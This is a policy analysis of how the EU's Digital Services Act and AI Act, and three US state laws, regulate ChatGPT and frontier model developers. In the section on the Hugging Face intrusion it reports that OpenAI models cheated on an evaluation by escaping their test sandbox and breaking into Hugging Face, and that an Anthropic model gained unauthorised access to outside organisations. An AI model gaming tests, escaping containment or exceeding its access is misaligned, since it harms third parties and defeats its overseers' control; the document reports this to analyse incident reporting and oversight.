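Under the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), the European Commission designates online services because a large part of the public uses them, whereas the EU and the UK designate cloud companies because financial firms depend on them. The DSA's strictest duties have applied since 2023, and the Commission supervises the largest services. In August 2026 it designated OpenAI's ChatGPT, the first AI chatbot on a list of mostly social networks, marketplaces and search engines.

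### The user threshold

Under the Digital Services Act (Council of the EU, 2022), an online platform or search engine with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU, about 10% of the population, becomes "very large" once the Commission designates it. Companies count their own users, averaged over six months. If the Commission relies on other information instead, the company has 10 working days to respond.

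The Commission must end a service's designation when the service has stayed below the threshold for a year. PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026) reports that it did so for the pornography site Stripchat in May 2025.

The Commission designates individual services rather than whole companies, so Google Search and YouTube are designated separately. It designated WhatsApp in January 2026 because of Channels, a feature for broadcasting messages to followers, which had 51.7 million users.

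Counting users is quick, but the count does not show whether those users could go elsewhere or whether other businesses depend on the service. The games platform Roblox is on the list with 46.6 million users and would come off it if that number stayed 4% lower for a year. A developer that sold its model only to banks would have almost no users to report, even if a fault in the model could affect every depositor in Europe.

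### What a very large service must do

Four months after designation, the company must have assessed the systemic risks of its service. It must repeat the assessment every year, and also before it launches any feature likely to have a critical effect on those risks. The law lists four groups of risk:

- the spread of illegal content
- harm to fundamental rights, including privacy, free expression and media pluralism
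- harm to elections, public debate and public security
- harm to public health, minors and people's physical and mental well-being, and gender-based violence.

The company must examine how the design of its service contributes to each risk, particularly the systems that recommend content and select advertisements. It must also consider deliberate manipulation, such as people using automated accounts to spread a false story.

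The company must then take "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against the risks it has found. Suppose a video app finds that many teenagers watch past midnight because the next video starts by itself. It could turn off autoplay for minors in the evening and measure whether they stop earlier. The law lists possible types of measure, such as changes to design or moderation, but leaves the choice largely to the company.

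An outside auditor checks the company's compliance at least once a year. The auditor must not have sold the company related services in the previous 12 months, and its fee must not depend on the result. But Olaizola Rosenblat (2026) points out in *ChatGPT, Roblox Face Tough EU Rules. Implementation Is the Hard Part* that the company selects and pays the auditor. If the auditor recommends changes, the company has a month to adopt them or explain why it will not. It must publish the risk assessment and the audit report within three months of receiving the report, although it can remove confidential information.

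Independent researchers can also apply for internal data to study systemic risks. A national authority vets the researchers and sends the request to the company, which can ask for changes if sharing the data would expose trade secrets or weaken security. The German authority had received eight applications by the end of 2025, and PPC Land reports that six were withdrawn. The detailed rules for such requests had taken effect only that October.

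According to Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Is Now A “Very Large Online Search Engine” In The EU* (2026), the Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover, or up to €1.2 billion on a turnover of €20 billion. Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026) cites estimates that compliance costs a single large platform from $150 million to €260 million a year. The lower estimate comes from the research arm of CCIA, a technology trade association.

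### How ChatGPT became a search engine

In October 2025 OpenAI reported that ChatGPT's search feature had an average of 120.4 million monthly users in the EU. The Commission took another ten months to designate it, and by then OpenAI was reporting 159.1 million for the six months to the end of March 2026. Both figures were far above the threshold for designation, but the Commission took that long because it had to decide whether a chatbot was the kind of service that the law covers.

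The DSA defines a search engine as a service that lets people search, in principle, all websites and returns results in any format. ChatGPT can search the web, but it writes an answer instead of listing links. In *Neue EU-Regulierung für ChatGPT wirft Fragen auf*, Mast (2026) considers ChatGPT's classification as a search engine defensible because the law does not prescribe a format and many people use chatbots as search engines. Mast adds that some of the DSA's rules fit a chatbot poorly because legislators wrote them for services that distribute other people's content.

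On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine and gave OpenAI until January 2027 to comply. The Commission's *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act* describes ChatGPT as a "hybrid service" that responds to users' prompts, "including by searching the web". According to Olaizola Rosenblat, OpenAI did not contest that description.

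The Commission could have called ChatGPT a platform as well as a search engine. Lorente and Gardhouse (2026) had argued for using both labels, partly because ChatGPT stores what users type and the customised chatbots they build. Stan (2026), in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform*, warns that the platform label might have implied that a model's answers are someone else's material, because platforms are generally not liable for what their users upload. This danger seems limited, because the DSA protects hosts only for information that users provide. To get that protection, OpenAI would still have had to persuade a court that its users, not its model, had provided the answers.

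Some duties are hard to apply to a chatbot under either label. Very large services that recommend content must offer a version that does not use a profile of the user. OpenAI could let people switch off ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations, but, as Olaizola Rosenblat observes, a user may reveal an illness or a political opinion in a single conversation, and the next answer will take it into account.

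Advertising raises a similar problem. A week before the designation, OpenAI began showing advertisements in ChatGPT across 31 markets. Advertisers can supply hints about the conversations they want to appear in. The DSA requires a public archive that shows which groups of people an advertisement was meant to reach, but OpenAI could argue that a hint describes a topic rather than a group of people. If that argument succeeded, the public might never learn that a company had asked to appear beside conversations about depression.

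### Whether the duties cover the chat

OpenAI's figure of 159.1 million is the number of people who used ChatGPT's search feature. Stan cites a Politico report that the designation leaves the many conversations without a search largely uncovered. The DSA should apply when a user asks for the names of the candidates in a local election, but it may not apply when the user then discusses with ChatGPT which candidate to vote for. Misinformation could do more damage in that discussion.

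Users cannot easily see where chat ends and search begins, because ChatGPT determines automatically when to search. MLex reports that a cross-party group of EU lawmakers has asked the Commission whether search and chat are one service or two, and whether treating them separately would leave gaps.

Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, suggest a way to cover both ChatGPT's search feature and its chat function without a second designation. The DSA requires a company to assess risks from its service "and its related systems, including algorithmic systems", and they argue that the chat function could be a related system of the search engine. Even if it is not, they say, OpenAI would have to examine how its model's design, from the training data to the choice of sources, affects the search feature's answers.

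There are good objections to the first argument. The law's preamble emphasises recommendation and advertising systems among those a company should examine. These help run the designated service, whereas people use the chat function for its own sake. Earlier designations also separated the functions of a single app. Vermeulen and Lemoine themselves note that the Commission designated Snapchat for its social network, not its messaging. That separation would mean little if every connected function were a related system. A broad reading would also let the Commission regulate a function without showing that it meets the legal definition of a search engine or platform.

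The comparison with Snapchat is imperfect, though, because Snapchat's messages pass privately between people and Snapchat does not write them. OpenAI's system writes ChatGPT's replies whether or not it has searched the web, and one conversation can contain both replies that use search and replies that don't. If a teenager asked ChatGPT for clinics that treat anxiety and then talked to it for an hour about feeling worthless, an assessment that covered only the list of clinics would miss most of the risk to the teenager's health.

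The related-systems argument is therefore fairly convincing for conversations that include a search, and weaker for those that don't. The Commission has left the question open by claiming investigative powers over the functions behind the service and, "where applicable, any related system". The AI Act places duties on the developer of the model underlying ChatGPT, but Mast thinks the DSA is particularly useful for examining how people use the finished service.

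The public may not learn for some time how OpenAI interprets its duties. The Commission receives a risk assessment when the company completes it, but the company can delay publication until after the audit. The Commission designated the first group of platforms in April 2023, and they published their assessments 19 months later, in November 2024. On the same timetable, OpenAI's first assessment would appear in March 2028.

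### Fines, commitments and court challenges

The Commission designated 19 services in April 2023 and had 28 on its list by the end of August 2026. By then it had fined three companies a total of €870 million.

| Company | Designated | Fined | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| X, then called Twitter | April 2023 | December 2025 | €120 million |
| Temu | May 2024 | May 2026 | €200 million |
| AliExpress | April 2023 | July 2026 | €550 million |

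The fine on X concerned its advertising archive, researchers' access to data and the misleading design of its blue tick. The decision against Temu, an online marketplace, dealt more directly with the central duty, because the Commission found that Temu had failed to properly assess the risks from illegal products. The case took 19 months from the opening of proceedings to the fine. Verfassungsblog estimates that investigations typically take 18 to 24 months. OpenAI could replace the model behind ChatGPT more than once in that time.

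The Commission can also accept a company's promises and make them binding, which is sometimes much quicker. In April 2024 TikTok launched an app in France and Spain that gave users points for watching videos. The Commission opened proceedings that month because TikTok had not first assessed the risks, including addiction among children. TikTok suspended the rewards within days, and in August it made a binding commitment not to bring them back in the EU. This case was easy in one respect, because one company could remove the risk by withdrawing one feature. In June 2025 AliExpress also made binding commitments, but the Commission kept investigating another part of its case and fined it a year later.

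Two companies from the first group challenged their designations at the EU's General Court and lost. One of them, the fashion retailer Zalando, sells its own goods alongside those of outside sellers. It argued that only users who saw the outside sellers' offers should count, which would have cut its total from about 83 million to about 30 million. In September 2025 the court held that the Commission could count all 83 million because Zalando could not show which of them had seen those offers.

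The Zalando ruling makes it harder for a company to avoid designation by claiming that only part of a mixed service counts. It does less to settle the dispute over ChatGPT, because the figure OpenAI reported for search alone was already above the threshold. A rule for counting users also does not determine which functions a company must assess.

Amazon challenged the threshold itself, arguing that its marketplace did not create systemic risks and that the duties interfered unjustifiably with its freedom to do business. In November 2025 the court accepted that the duties interfered with this freedom but found the interference justified, because legislators could reasonably assume that marketplaces with more than 45 million users pose systemic risks, for instance by spreading illegal products. The Commission therefore did not need to estimate how much damage Amazon's marketplace might do, whereas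 Judge Collyer had required such an estimate from the American Council in the MetLife case. Both companies said they would appeal.

### What the assessments and audits have shown

The fines show that the Commission enforces the duties, but not whether the yearly assessments make services safer. A coalition of civil-society groups that read the first assessments complained in 2025 that companies had concentrated on what users post and had not looked closely enough at how their own designs cause harm. The groups also found little data on whether the companies' measures worked.

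A board of national regulators must summarise the main risks and the best responses every year. According to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Digital Services Act report lays out landscape of systemic risks online*, the board's first report drew on the companies' assessments and audits as well as independent sources. It highlighted measures including software that detects emojis used as code for selling drugs. Other platforms may find that example useful, but a regulator would also want to know whether drug sales fell or sellers switched to other emojis. *Identifying and assessing systemic risks and mitigation measures* (2026) criticises the report as largely a "descriptive compilation" that fails to deliver the risk-based approach the law promises.

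Audits cannot easily fill this gap. An auditor can check whether a company has published an archive of advertisements, but it is much harder to judge whether the company has done enough to protect teenagers' mental health, because the law does not say how much remaining harm is acceptable. The auditor may also have only the company's own measurements, and the law allows auditors to skip parts of the service if they explain why.

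### Harm that crosses several services

The DSA requires companies to make their risk assessments "specific to their services". This suits a risk that one company creates and can reduce, but a false story often moves between services. Suppose someone uses a chatbot to write 50 Reddit posts claiming that polling stations will close two hours early. ChatGPT's search feature finds the posts and repeats the claim, with links. A user posts a screenshot of the answer on TikTok, where thousands of people see it, and some of them post it back on Reddit as proof.

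Reddit could report that it removed most of the posts within a day, OpenAI could say that ChatGPT cited its sources, and TikTok could say that the video was one of millions. All of this might be true, yet the story gained credibility because it moved between the three services. The DSA partly addresses this by requiring each company to consider manipulation of its service and foreseeable effects on elections, so a careful assessment would mention material arriving from elsewhere. But OpenAI cannot see how Reddit moderates its posts, and Reddit cannot see how often ChatGPT repeats them. Tech Policy Press' *What to Do with the Long-Awaited DSA Systemic Risk Assessments* observes that companies also have an incentive to focus on the areas they control most, such as enforcing their own terms of use.

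Harm can also build up across services without passing from one to another. Suppose a local newspaper gets 100,000 visits a month from three search services and needs 60,000 to survive. Each service starts to answer questions directly, and the newspaper loses 15,000 monthly visits from each as a result. It could survive any one of these losses, but all three together leave it with only 55,000 visits. Each company could truthfully report a moderate effect on media pluralism in its assessment, and nobody would have to add the three effects together.

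Researchers are in a better position to do so because they can request data from several companies. Vermeulen and Lemoine report that the research group AlgorithmWatch is using this right to study whether Google's AI-written summaries take readers away from news sites. ChatGPT's designation will let researchers request similar data from OpenAI. They could then compare how the two services affect the same news sites, if the companies supply comparable data.

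The law allows companies to reduce shared risks together. Its preamble says they should cooperate where a risk affects several services, and its list of possible measures includes joint codes of conduct. When a significant risk concerns several very large services, the Commission can invite them to draw up a code with specific commitments and ways to measure progress. In the polling example, Reddit could agree to warn OpenAI about false election posts, and OpenAI could agree to stop citing them within an hour of a warning. In the newspaper example, the companies would have to be more careful, because rivals that jointly decide how much traffic to send to publishers could breach competition law.

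These codes are voluntary. Auditors check whether companies keep the commitments they have signed, but a company can refuse to sign or can leave, as Twitter left the EU's code on disinformation in 2023. If signatories systematically fail to comply with a code, the Commission can only "invite" them to take the necessary action. It can still investigate a company for failing to reduce the risks from its own service, but it then has to show what that company should have done on its own.

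The Commission has a stronger power in a crisis. If the board of national regulators recommends it, the Commission can order several very large services at once to assess whether they are contributing to a serious threat to public security or public health, and to take measures against it for up to three months. The companies still choose the measures. The false story about polling stations might qualify if it led to violence, but a collapse in bond prices probably would not.

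## General-purpose models with systemic risk under the EU AI Act

The Digital Services Act covers ChatGPT because so many people use it. The EU's AI Act places extra duties on the developer of the underlying model, mainly because of how much computation went into training it. The Act calls such a model a "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk". These duties have applied since August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later.

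### The definition, phrase by phrase

The Act defines systemic risk first as a risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models". High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed what the most advanced models can do. Helping a novice design a dangerous virus might qualify, but wrongly rejecting one in ten suitable job applicants would not, however many employers used the model, because a mediocre model can make the same mistake.

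The risk must also have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' "reach" or because of "actual or reasonably foreseeable negative effects" on health, public security, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole. A model with few customers can therefore still pose a systemic risk if it could do enough damage. The definition does not mention financial stability, although a market crash would presumably count as harm to society.

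Finally, the risk must be one that "can be propagated at scale across the value chain". This resembles the meaning of systemic risk in finance, but a value chain runs from suppliers to their customers, whereas in a banking panic trouble also spreads between firms at the same level. The Act's preamble comes closer to the financial meaning when it mentions an event that causes a "chain reaction" across a whole city or field of activity, but that example is not part of the legal test.

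The Act therefore mostly follows the other meaning of systemic risk, harm on a very large scale, and adds that the harm must be able to spread down the supply chain. This definition fits a fault inside a hub but fits the bond sell-off poorly, because a provider could argue that the number of investors using its model caused the price collapse, rather than any capability unique to advanced models. *Recital 111*, in the Act's preamble, states the underlying assumption that "systemic risks result from particularly high capabilities".

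### Counting the computation

The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single additions or multiplications). That is 100 times the level at which a model that generates language counts as general-purpose, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow*.

Engineers estimate training compute with a simple formula:

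training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the numbers a model learns, and tokens are the short pieces of text it learns from. For each token, training takes about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. If a model uses only some of its parameters for each token, engineers count only those.

Suppose two companies train models called Alder and Birch on the same amount of text.

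| | Alder | Birch |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 150 billion | 50 billion |
| Training tokens | 20 trillion | 20 trillion |
| Estimated operations | 1.8 × 10²⁵ | 0.6 × 10²⁵ |
| Above the threshold? | Yes | No |

On 10,000 chips that each perform 400 trillion useful operations a second, Alder's training would take about 52 days and Birch's about 17.

The formula covers only the main training run. Under Recital 111, developers should also count the computation used in other work meant to make the model more capable before release, such as fine-tuning and generating synthetic data. If Birch's developer used another 0.5 × 10²⁵ operations to let the model practise tasks and learn from its scores, the total would be 1.1 × 10²⁵ and Birch would exceed the threshold too.

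### Notification, rebuttal and designation

Alder's developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting the condition or of learning that it will, according to the European Commission's *Article 52* page. Because companies plan large training runs in advance, the two weeks may begin before training has finished.

With its notification, the developer can argue that Alder is an exception because its specific characteristics mean it poses no systemic risk. The developer might show that Alder performs far worse than the best current models. If the Commission finds the evidence insufficient, Alder remains in the class. The burden of proof is therefore on the developer, whereas in the MetLife case it was on the American Council.

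The Commission can also designate a model below the Act's compute threshold, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. It applies the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act. Most of these concern the model itself, such as its size, training data, autonomy and the tools it can use. But the criteria also include the number of registered users, and a model is presumed to have a high impact on the EU market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it.

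If Birch screened job applications for 12,000 European employers, the Commission could argue that its reach alone justifies designation. Recital 111 supports this argument, since it would include a model with high-impact capabilities "or significant impact on the internal market due to its reach". Birch's developer would point to the Act's definition, which covers only risks specific to high-impact capabilities. The developer would have the stronger argument on wording because the definition is in the binding part of the law, but the Commission could reply that the reach criteria would otherwise have very little effect.

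In practice, counting registered business users can also miss the kind of hidden dependence that worries financial regulators. If the 12,000 employers buy recruitment software from three vendors, and only the vendors have accounts with Birch's developer, Birch has three registered business users.

A developer whose model the Commission has designated can ask for a reassessment after six months, if it has new reasons. The Commission must publish an up-to-date list of the models in the class, while protecting trade secrets. As of early December 2026, it does not appear to have published such a list, or any decision designating a model. Models above the threshold belong to the class without a decision, so it may still have members. But without a list, a bank that wants to know whether the extra duties apply to its supplier's model has to estimate the training compute or ask the supplier.

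### Whether compute is a good proxy

Developers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less computation. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, Ho and colleagues (2024) estimated that the computation needed for a given level of performance had halved about every eight months. At that rate, a company could match Alder eight months later with 0.9 × 10²⁵ operations, and the Act's presumption would not apply to the new model. A developer can also make a finished model more capable by giving it better tools or letting it work longer on each problem, neither of which counts as training. In *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), Sara Hooker argues that the relationship between compute and risk is too uncertain, and changes too quickly, for a fixed threshold to work well.

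The threshold can also catch too many models. The research group Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train GPT-4, which it released in 2023. The Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the best models, which have improved greatly since then. A model like Alder could therefore exceed the threshold without having high-impact capabilities, and its developer would have to prove this through the rebuttal procedure.

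*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) defends compute as a first filter. A developer can measure it before release, when nobody knows what the model can do, and a high threshold spares small companies the cost of testing for dangers their models are unlikely to pose. Regulators can then look more closely at the remaining models. The Act allows for this approach because developers can rebut the presumption, and the Commission can add models below the threshold, change the threshold, or supplement it with capability tests.

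This is a good defence of the Act's design, but it depends on the Commission using those powers. If the Commission never designates a model below the threshold, developers of efficient models will escape the duties no matter how capable their models become.

Compute is a flawed way to identify hubs because it does not measure dependence, and no adjustment would fix that. Alder might have three customers while half of Europe's employers rely on Birch. A regulator could correct the threshold for every improvement in training methods and still place the extra duties on Alder instead of Birch.

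### The duties and the Code of Practice

Every developer of a general-purpose model sold in the EU must document it, give information to companies that build on it, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. If the model has systemic risk, the developer must also evaluate it, including by attacking it to find weaknesses; assess and reduce systemic risks; report serious incidents; and protect the model against theft and misuse (The Star, *AI models with systemic risks given pointers on how to comply*, 2025).

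The law describes these duties in a few lines. A voluntary Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, fills in the detail. Its safety and security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk and requires developers always to examine four dangers:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- loss of human control over the model
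- cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of people.

If Alder's developer signs the Code, it first writes a framework explaining how it will judge risk. For cyberattacks, it might set the threshold at being able to break into a well-defended network without human help. It then tests Alder, normally with outside evaluators as well as its own staff, and estimates how likely serious harm is. If Alder reaches the threshold, the developer needs safeguards that reduce the risk to what it defined as acceptable in the framework. Before release, the developer sends a report on the results to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. It continues to monitor the model afterwards.

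The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that the Code also requires a developer to assign four responsibilities within the company: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance. The developer must give the people responsible enough staff, money, information and computing power. These requirements resemble bank governance more than product testing, and they address the familiar problem of everyone assuming that somebody else is checking.

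Developers decide much of the substance themselves. In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, Martino Lena (2026) objects that they take positions on what "safe" means, which evaluations are conclusive and when to stop testing, but do not have to disclose these as decisions. Two developers could run the same test on equally dangerous models and reach opposite conclusions because one had set a higher risk threshold. Martino Lena proposes a public classification of such choices, so that the AI Office could compare them without dictating them. This would help, but the Office will eventually have to decide that some choice is unacceptable.

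Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI have signed the Code, according to Soares (2026) in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. Elon Musk's AI company signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta did not sign. Developers that refuse to sign still have to meet the Act's duties. Under the rule reproduced in Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models*, a developer that follows neither an approved code nor a European standard must show the Commission other adequate means of compliance. Signing does not guarantee that a developer has complied, because codes do not create a legal presumption of conformity.

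### What the Code requires about interaction

The Code recognises that AI systems can cause harm together. Its appendix on the sources of systemic risk lists a model's tendency towards "colluding" with other AI models or systems, and "mis-coordination or conflict" with them. Developers who sign the Code agree to consider such sources when they identify risks. So if there is reason to think that a model might cause systemic harm by colluding with others, its developer has a limited duty to consider that possibility.

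The duty would do little to help the pharmacies whose ordering agents cause a shortage. Suppose one of the five providers takes the appendix seriously and simulates the 200 agents that run on its own model. All 200 double their orders when a drug looks scarce, but the wholesaler runs out only if more than 300 do so, so the simulation shows no shortage. The provider would have to include agents built on its rivals' models to discover the danger. It might be able to buy access to those models, but the Code does not clearly require this, and the provider could not change them if it found a problem.

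The provider could also decide that the shortage is outside the Code, because a drug shortage is not one of the four risks that developers must always examine, and doubling an order when supplies look low does not take an advanced model. The Code therefore supports requiring developers to consider interaction and sometimes test for it, but not requiring several developers to prevent a harm that none of them can prevent alone.

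The AI Office is better placed to run such a test because it can demand access to models from several developers. It could put agents from all five providers in one simulated market. The Act lets the Office evaluate models to investigate systemic risks, and this power does not appear to be limited to one model at a time. The Office would still have to show that the shortage was a systemic risk as the Act defines it, and it would need staff with the time and skill to build the simulation.

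### Powers and staff

Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office has been able to demand documents, evaluate models itself and require developers to correct problems. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million, half of what it would be under the Digital Services Act. For a start-up with a turnover of €100 million, it is €15 million, or 15% of turnover. Developers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

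The Commission can also remove a model from the market. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier said on 11 September that "in extreme cases" it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). This is a stronger power than the EU has over cloud companies. But withdrawing a widely used model would be disruptive, as cutting banks off from their cloud provider would be, and it would not affect downloaded copies of an open model.

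The AI Office is small for this job. According to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, 36 people work in the unit that evaluates models. A Commission official gave Soares slightly different figures: 145 staff in six teams, of whom 34 work on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety. The Commission has asked for 38 more in the 2027 budget. A report by the organisation Pour Demain recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models alone by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*

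Chloé Touzet of the campaign group SaferAI told Soares that the Office should focus on the few companies with the most capable models. That is sensible for dangers such as cyberattacks, but a less capable model with 12,000 business customers would then get little attention.

### The first requests for information

On 24 August the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to model developers. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Office now expects developers to have checked whether their models pose systemic risk, prepared their documents and either signed the Code or complied in some other way. Developers of models with systemic risk were also asked about their extra duties. Mätzler, whose firm represents model developers, had found the Office "very cooperative" before the requests.

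Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the questions covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright, and that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, did not name the companies. The Office has also opened channels for complaints, for whistleblowers and for companies that build on other developers' models. The last channel could help find hubs, because these companies may notice before the developer does a fault that affects every product built on the same model.

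### The Hugging Face intrusion

The enforcement powers took effect just after an unusually clear test case. In July 2026, OpenAI was running an internal cybersecurity evaluation of two models, including its flagship, Sol. Stan reports that, to cheat on the evaluation, the models escaped the test environment through a previously unknown flaw in another company's software, reached the internet and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data.

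The Digital SME Alliance, which represents smaller European technology companies, complained that Europe had met the incident with "silence". OpenAI described the intrusion on its website, and *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) records that the company also disclosed it to the AI Office. A more justified complaint is that regulators depended on the developer to tell them, since the Office had no independent way to see what was happening inside OpenAI's test environment. Hungary has since proposed placing EU safety teams inside the leading developers, according to Martino Lena.

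The Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents "without undue delay", as quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. The Code sets deadlines by type of harm, such as five days for a serious cybersecurity breach and two for severe disruption of critical infrastructure. But the law does not make clear how serious an incident must be before it has to be reported. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* found that OpenAI filed no formal report in a later case known as RubyGems, although the AI Office knew of the incident and was in contact with the company.

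Herbosch considers the Hugging Face intrusion reportable but warns that future incidents may not be. One possible gap is in the Act's definition of a general-purpose model, which excludes models that developers use for research or prototyping before putting them on the market. If only an unreleased model had broken out, OpenAI could have argued that the reporting duty did not yet apply. The Commission could answer that the Act requires developers to assess risks from a model's development as well as its use. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers disagree about how far the Act reaches in such cases. The gap is serious because developers test their most capable models before release, and an unreleased model can still break into another company's computers.

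In October Virkkunen said that the AI Office had asked about security, outside evaluation and how developers monitor the use of their models. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), relaying a Euronews report, connects the requests to OpenAI and Anthropic with two incidents: the Hugging Face intrusion and a case in which an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. The Office had decided that the documents the companies disclosed voluntarily were insufficient. It does not appear to have fined any model developer yet.

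The intrusion affected another company, but the fault was inside one hub, OpenAI, which ran both the models and the test. Better isolation of the test environment could have prevented the intrusion. The Act's duties to test, secure and report suit this kind of case, so the incident provides little evidence of how the AI Office would handle interaction harm.

### Supervising systems as well as models

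Many harms depend on the finished product. A model might give sound medical information in the developer's tests but dangerous advice in an app that removes its warnings. Originally, the AI Office could supervise such a product only if the same provider had developed both the product and the model. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) extended the Office's role to cases where the two were developed by different companies in the same corporate group. It also gave the Office authority over AI systems that are, or are part of, a very large platform or search engine.

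ChatGPT is covered on both grounds, because OpenAI makes the underlying model and the Commission has designated the service as a very large search engine. But if IBM builds a product on OpenAI's model, the AI Office supervises the model and a national authority normally supervises the product. If a national authority suspects that a product supervised by the AI Office breaks the rules, it can ask the Office to act, and the Office must answer within four months.

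For the systems it supervises, the Office can enter business premises in the EU, copy records, question staff and order a company to explain how its system works. It can also make a company's promises binding and impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover, or about €2.7 million a day for a company with an annual turnover of €20 billion. The detailed procedure is unfinished, and the Future of Life Institute's November 2026 *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on AI Office Enforcement Proceedings* calls for better protection of outsiders who give the Commission information.

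The same amending law postponed the Act's main duties for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, until December 2027, or August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products. Until then, the Office can mostly enforce bans on particular practices and transparency rules. For very large platforms and search engines, it must start from the risk assessments and audits under the Digital Services Act. Officials enforcing one of the two laws can use information obtained under the other only if the company agrees. This could keep the people who know most about ChatGPT's risks from using each other's evidence.

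The Office's exclusive authority also has exceptions. CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* lists law enforcement, border management and certain systems of financial institutions among them. After the bond sell-off, the AI Office could therefore question the developers of the three or four models, but not necessarily the investment firms that had moved money on the models' advice.

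## Large AI developers in US law, and the choice between model, company and system

The EU AI Act attaches extra duties to models. Three American states, like the EU, count training computation, but they use it to identify companies, and their laws cover some of what those companies do before they release anything. Dean Ball, a policy researcher, and Ketan Ramakrishnan, a law professor, would choose the companies without counting computation.

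### Three state laws with the same tests

California enacted the first of these laws, SB 53, in September 2025. DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025) gives the law's starting date as 1 January 2026. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act take effect a year later. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) report in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* that the governor signed the Illinois act on 6 July 2026.

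All three laws define a frontier model as a general-purpose model whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning by its developer. That is ten times the EU threshold, so the hypothetical model Alder would count in Europe but not in California. A company that trains such a model is a "frontier developer". It becomes a "large frontier developer", without an official having to designate it, if it and its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

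The Californian law in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) requires every frontier developer to publish a short report with each new frontier model, report critical safety incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Large developers must also publish a framework that explains how they test for dangerous capabilities, protect unreleased models and decide whether to release them. They must send the state a summary, normally every three months, of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of their models.

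A large developer breaks the law if it does not follow its own framework. This makes a voluntary promise binding, but the company still writes the promise and can limit its obligations by promising little. It can also weaken the framework later, although it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

The laws differ mainly in enforcement.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
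| Takes effect | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audits from January 2028 |
| Incident reports go to | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
| Usual deadline for reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Yearly outside audit | No | No | Yes |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

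These penalties are small. A company with revenue of $20 billion would pay at most $1 million for a first violation, compared with hundreds of millions under the AI Act. The American penalties also apply only to large developers. A start-up with revenue of $400 million has to report incidents but faces none of these penalties if it doesn't.

The audit in Illinois may matter more. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor must see unredacted documents, neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee must not depend on the result. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving the report. But the auditor checks only whether the developer has complied with the law and its own framework, not whether the framework is strict enough.

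New York and Illinois will also maintain something close to a list of hubs. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires large developers to file a statement of who owns them and to share the cost of supervision. The state publishes the names of those that have filed. A company that fails to file can face a penalty of $1,000 a day, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428* (2026). The supervisor is the financial regulator that once wanted to call Twitter "systemically important", but the new law has no test for how many others depend on a developer.

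### What the legislators left out

Earlier versions of these laws were stricter. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee records that legislators raised SB 53's revenue test from $100 million to $500 million and dropped a plan to require independent audits starting in 2030. New York originally defined a large developer as one that had spent more than $100 million in total on computation to train frontier models, according to JD Supra. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that the state replaced this test with California's revenue test and cut the maximum penalties from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million.

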